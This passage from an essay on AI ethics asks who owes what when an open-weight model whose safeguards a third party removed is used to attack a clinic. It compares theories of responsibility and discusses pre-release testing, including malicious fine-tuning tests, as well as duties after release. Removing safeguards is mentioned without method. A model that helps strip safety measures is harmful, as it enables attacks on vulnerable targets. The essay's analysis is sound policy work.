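Gunnemyr objects that taking part in an unjust system is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a duty to change it. For example, a security company that has never touched an open model may be well placed to protect clinics, while a student who once downloaded one can do almost nothing. Asking everyone to stop blaming and work together also risks letting culpable people off lightly. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* makes this complaint about American voters who reelected George W. Bush during the Iraq war, and it would also apply to a reckless developer.

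A duty to improve the system doesn't restore the clinic's records, either. In "Distributing Responsibilities" (2001), the political philosopher David Miller asked who has the responsibility to put a bad situation right, which he called remedial responsibility. He thought we have to hold somebody responsible for relieving suffering, because it is "morally intolerable" to let it continue when someone could relieve it (quoted by the philosopher Thom Brooks).

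Miller chose that person or group by its connections to the victims, and by 2007 he listed six. A group might have caused the harm, be morally to blame for it, or be responsible for the outcome in a weaker sense that doesn't require blame. It might also have benefited, be able to help, or belong to the same community as the victims. None of these automatically takes priority. Miller wrote mainly about nations, and Brooks notes in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations* that on Miller's view a nation may have to help even if it neither caused the suffering nor did anything wrong.

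That flexibility is also the theory's main weakness. Brooks, in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objects that those who caused the harm and are to blame for it may not have to repair it. If a rich hospital charity can help the clinic more easily than the thief can, the charity might be held responsible for the repair instead. Brooks adds that no international body ensures that the responsible nation helps. The clinic would have a similar problem collecting from a foreign company.

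### Responsibility that follows control

The most recent of these accounts is *Responsibility follows control* by Dries Buytaert (2026), who founded Drupal, free software for running websites. Buytaert argues that each party should answer for the choices it controlled. A model's developer controls training, testing and release. A host controls its checks on uploaded files, and a company that builds a product on the model controls what data and tools the product can use. Users are responsible for deliberate misuse.

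For example, anyone can use his own project, Drupal, to run a fraudulent website, and he thinks the project isn't responsible merely because the site uses its code. But when someone privately reports a security flaw, the project controls when site owners learn of it and get a fix.

Buytaert applies the principle to blame after harm and to duties beforehand. He compares AI with cars, where the government sets safety standards for manufacturers and requires drivers to pass a test and bars to hold a licence, which they can lose. In many states, a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be liable if the customer later hurts someone. A single accident can involve several people who each had a different chance to prevent it.

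The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that we usually hold people responsible only if they had some control over what happened. But control is a poor guide to who should help a victim, because the people who had it may have no money or may have disappeared. Requiring control also seems to let a developer end its responsibility by giving up control.

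### Who owes the clinic what

Applied to the attack on the clinic, the four accounts give these results:

| Account | Before release | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Floridi | Each party knows it may answer in full, so it has reason to check the others | All contributors are fully responsible by default, with exceptions for those who could hardly have avoided the harm |
| Young | Developers, hosts and clinics work together to make such attacks less likely | The user and anyone else at fault deserve blame, and everyone keeps working on the conditions that made the attack easy |
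| Miller | Little, until somebody needs help | Whoever has the strongest connections to the clinic's loss pays to restore the records |
| Buytaert | The developer tests the model and decides whether to publish, and the host sets up checks on files | The user answers for the attack, the third party for removing the safeguards, and the developer and host for any bad choices of their own |

All four leave room to blame the user. They differ most if the police never find the user. Under the control principle, the clinic may have to pay for its own recovery if the developer and host acted reasonably and nobody can identify the third party. Miller would still look for somebody to pay, either the developer, which caused part of the harm and may have profited from the model, or the clinic's own government, which can afford to help and belongs to the same community. Young would call on everyone to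 make the next attack harder, which does little for this clinic.

Floridi's account fits this case least well because he designed it for harm that results from innocent acts, and the user committed a crime. It better suits an accident in which nobody made a bad choice, such as two companies' AI agents jointly disrupting a supplier's deliveries. The other three accounts mostly address different questions, so we can use all of them. Control helps us decide who deserves blame and who should have prevented the attack, Miller's connections help us decide who pays, and Young's model covers the weak security that made the clinic an easy target.

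The host's responsibility can change over time. If it had no reason to suspect the altered copy when the third party uploaded it, it did nothing wrong by hosting it. Once someone reports the copy, the host can choose whether to keep offering it. Removing one copy may not achieve much. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel) reports that thousands of models with their safeguards removed are available on Hugging Face. But removing the reported copy is the one thing the host can easily do, so it would be odd to excuse it from doing so.

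### Giving up control by choice

The developer of a closed model can withdraw it from every user after release, which nobody can do with weights that people have already downloaded. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models for all its customers worldwide.

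It would be strange if being unable to switch a model off cleared its developer of responsibility. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models. One keeps its model closed, watches for misuse, and bans some criminals but misses others. The other publishes its model and then ignores how it is used. If only present control mattered, the first company would be responsible for attacks made with its model and the second would not. Any company could then avoid responsibility by giving up its ability to prevent harm.

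The usual solution is to look back to the last moment when the person still had a choice. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time to avoid a pedestrian, but we blame the driver for choosing to drink and then drive. Buytaert accepts a version of this, writing that if a model made catastrophic harm much easier, its release might be the last moment when anyone had meaningful control. The same reasoning applies to smaller harms, although the benefits of a release can more easily outweigh them.

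The developer then answers for what it had reason to expect when it published. It doesn't answer for everything that anyone later does with the model. Another of Parfit's examples shows how to judge such a decision. Parfit imagines that ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and we don't know which. We can close one of three floodgates:

| | Miners are in shaft A | Miners are in shaft B |
|---|---|---|
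| Close gate 1 | 10 live | 0 live |
| Close gate 2 | 0 live | 10 live |
| Close gate 3 | 9 live | 9 live |

If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, closing gate 1 or gate 2 saves five people on average and closing gate 3 saves nine, so we ought to close gate 3. Yet we know in advance that gate 3 isn't the best choice, because one of the other gates would save all ten. Parfit thought blame depends on what people had reason to believe at the time, so nobody should blame us for the one who dies.

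Delaying a model for a month of testing may be the right decision even if the tests find nothing wrong and critics say the month was wasted. It may also be right even if the model turns out to be dangerous despite the tests and critics say the developer should never have published it. By the same standard, a developer that published without testing was reckless even if nobody has misused its model so far.

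Because an open release can't be undone, testing is worth more to an open developer than to a closed one. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of containing a danger that would cause $1 million of harm a month, and a test would catch that danger 80% of the time. A closed provider might notice the harm and stop it after two months, so the test would prevent an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $2 million = $80,000 of harm. If criminals could go on using an open model for two years, the same test would prevent an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $24 million = $960,000, so the open developer should be willing to spend twelve times as much on it.

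### What a developer still owes

Testing has to cover what people will do to the model after its release. In the clinic example, the safeguards worked until the third party removed them, so a developer that tested only the original version would have learned little about the attack. OpenAI did this kind of testing in 2025, when it delayed an open-weight model called gpt-oss. Petropoulos and colleagues describe how the company trained the model to carry out malicious tasks to see how dangerous a modified version could be. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than other available models and released it.

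Petropoulos and colleagues thought this approach seemed sensible but had two problems. OpenAI was comparing its model with a baseline that kept changing, and no one outside the company oversaw its decision. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable open models without presenting comparable tests. A year later, Z.ai did at least spend two weeks testing GLM-5.3's safeguards.

The developer also has to tell people what it has learned. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI encourages developers of open models to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and communicating risks to the people who build on their models. They also cite a study in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training when they adapted it, and standard tests sometimes did not detect the change. A company adapting a model for its customers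 can check for this problem only if it knows about it.

Some duties continue after release because the developer still controls part of what happens. It can't recall a model, but it can keep someone available to receive reports of new dangers, as Drupal does, and pass them to hosts and to companies that use the model. A detailed public warning may also help attackers, so the developer may have to tell defenders privately first. It can also publish a safer version, although criminals will keep the old one. Thompson's advice about organizations suggests giving a named person the job of responding to reports, so that the company can't later excuse a failure to respond by saying that everyone thought someone else was doing it.

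The duty to help people who can't protect themselves is the hardest to define. A developer that expects its model to find flaws in old medical software could pay for repairs, report the flaws to the software's makers before releasing the model, or fund security staff shared by several small clinics. Such help does more for a clinic than a warning that nobody there understands. But the duty has no obvious limit, and a developer shouldn't have to pay to fix every weakness that a hospital or government has neglected for years. It seems reasonable to expect more help when the developer profits from the release, when the release clearly increases the danger, and when the people in danger had no say in the release.

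Governments and other companies have to do much of this work. Petropoulos and colleagues call for stronger security at power grids and nuclear facilities and more rigorous screening of DNA orders. A developer can't impose these measures, but it can tell the people in charge what its model can do.

### Whether these duties favor large companies

Buytaert, who firmly supports open weights, warns that rules only the largest laboratories can satisfy may protect those laboratories from competition without making anyone safer. The cost of testing makes this a serious objection. If a full set of tests costs $2 million, that is 0.02% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 40% for one that earns $5 million. The small company might give up, leaving its customers dependent on a large one.

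He would therefore allow publication by default and have a government block a release only if it has clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. By catastrophic he means mass deaths or something comparably bad, so ordinary fraud and hacking wouldn't count. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence of an open model that dangerous, but he thought one would eventually appear. His test is for what governments may forbid, and a developer needs a stricter one when deciding whether to publish.

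Making the duties depend on the model, as Özcan and colleagues propose, partly answers the objection. A university that publishes a small translation model might then owe only some documentation. But a small company can't claim an exemption for a model that writes working exploits, because the clinic loses just as much whether the developer has five employees or 50,000.

Common rules can also protect careful companies. Young points out that governments often justify labor standards as a way to keep a level playing field, so that decent employers needn't fear being undercut by less scrupulous ones. If every developer has to test a dangerous model before publishing it, a careful developer no longer loses customers by waiting for the results. This protection extends only to competitors the rules cover, and a developer in another country may be free to ignore them.

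Governments could remove much of the extra cost to small companies by doing the tests themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI already assess open models. If they offered free testing before release, a small developer could get the evidence it needs. The developer would still have to read the results and decide whether to release the model.
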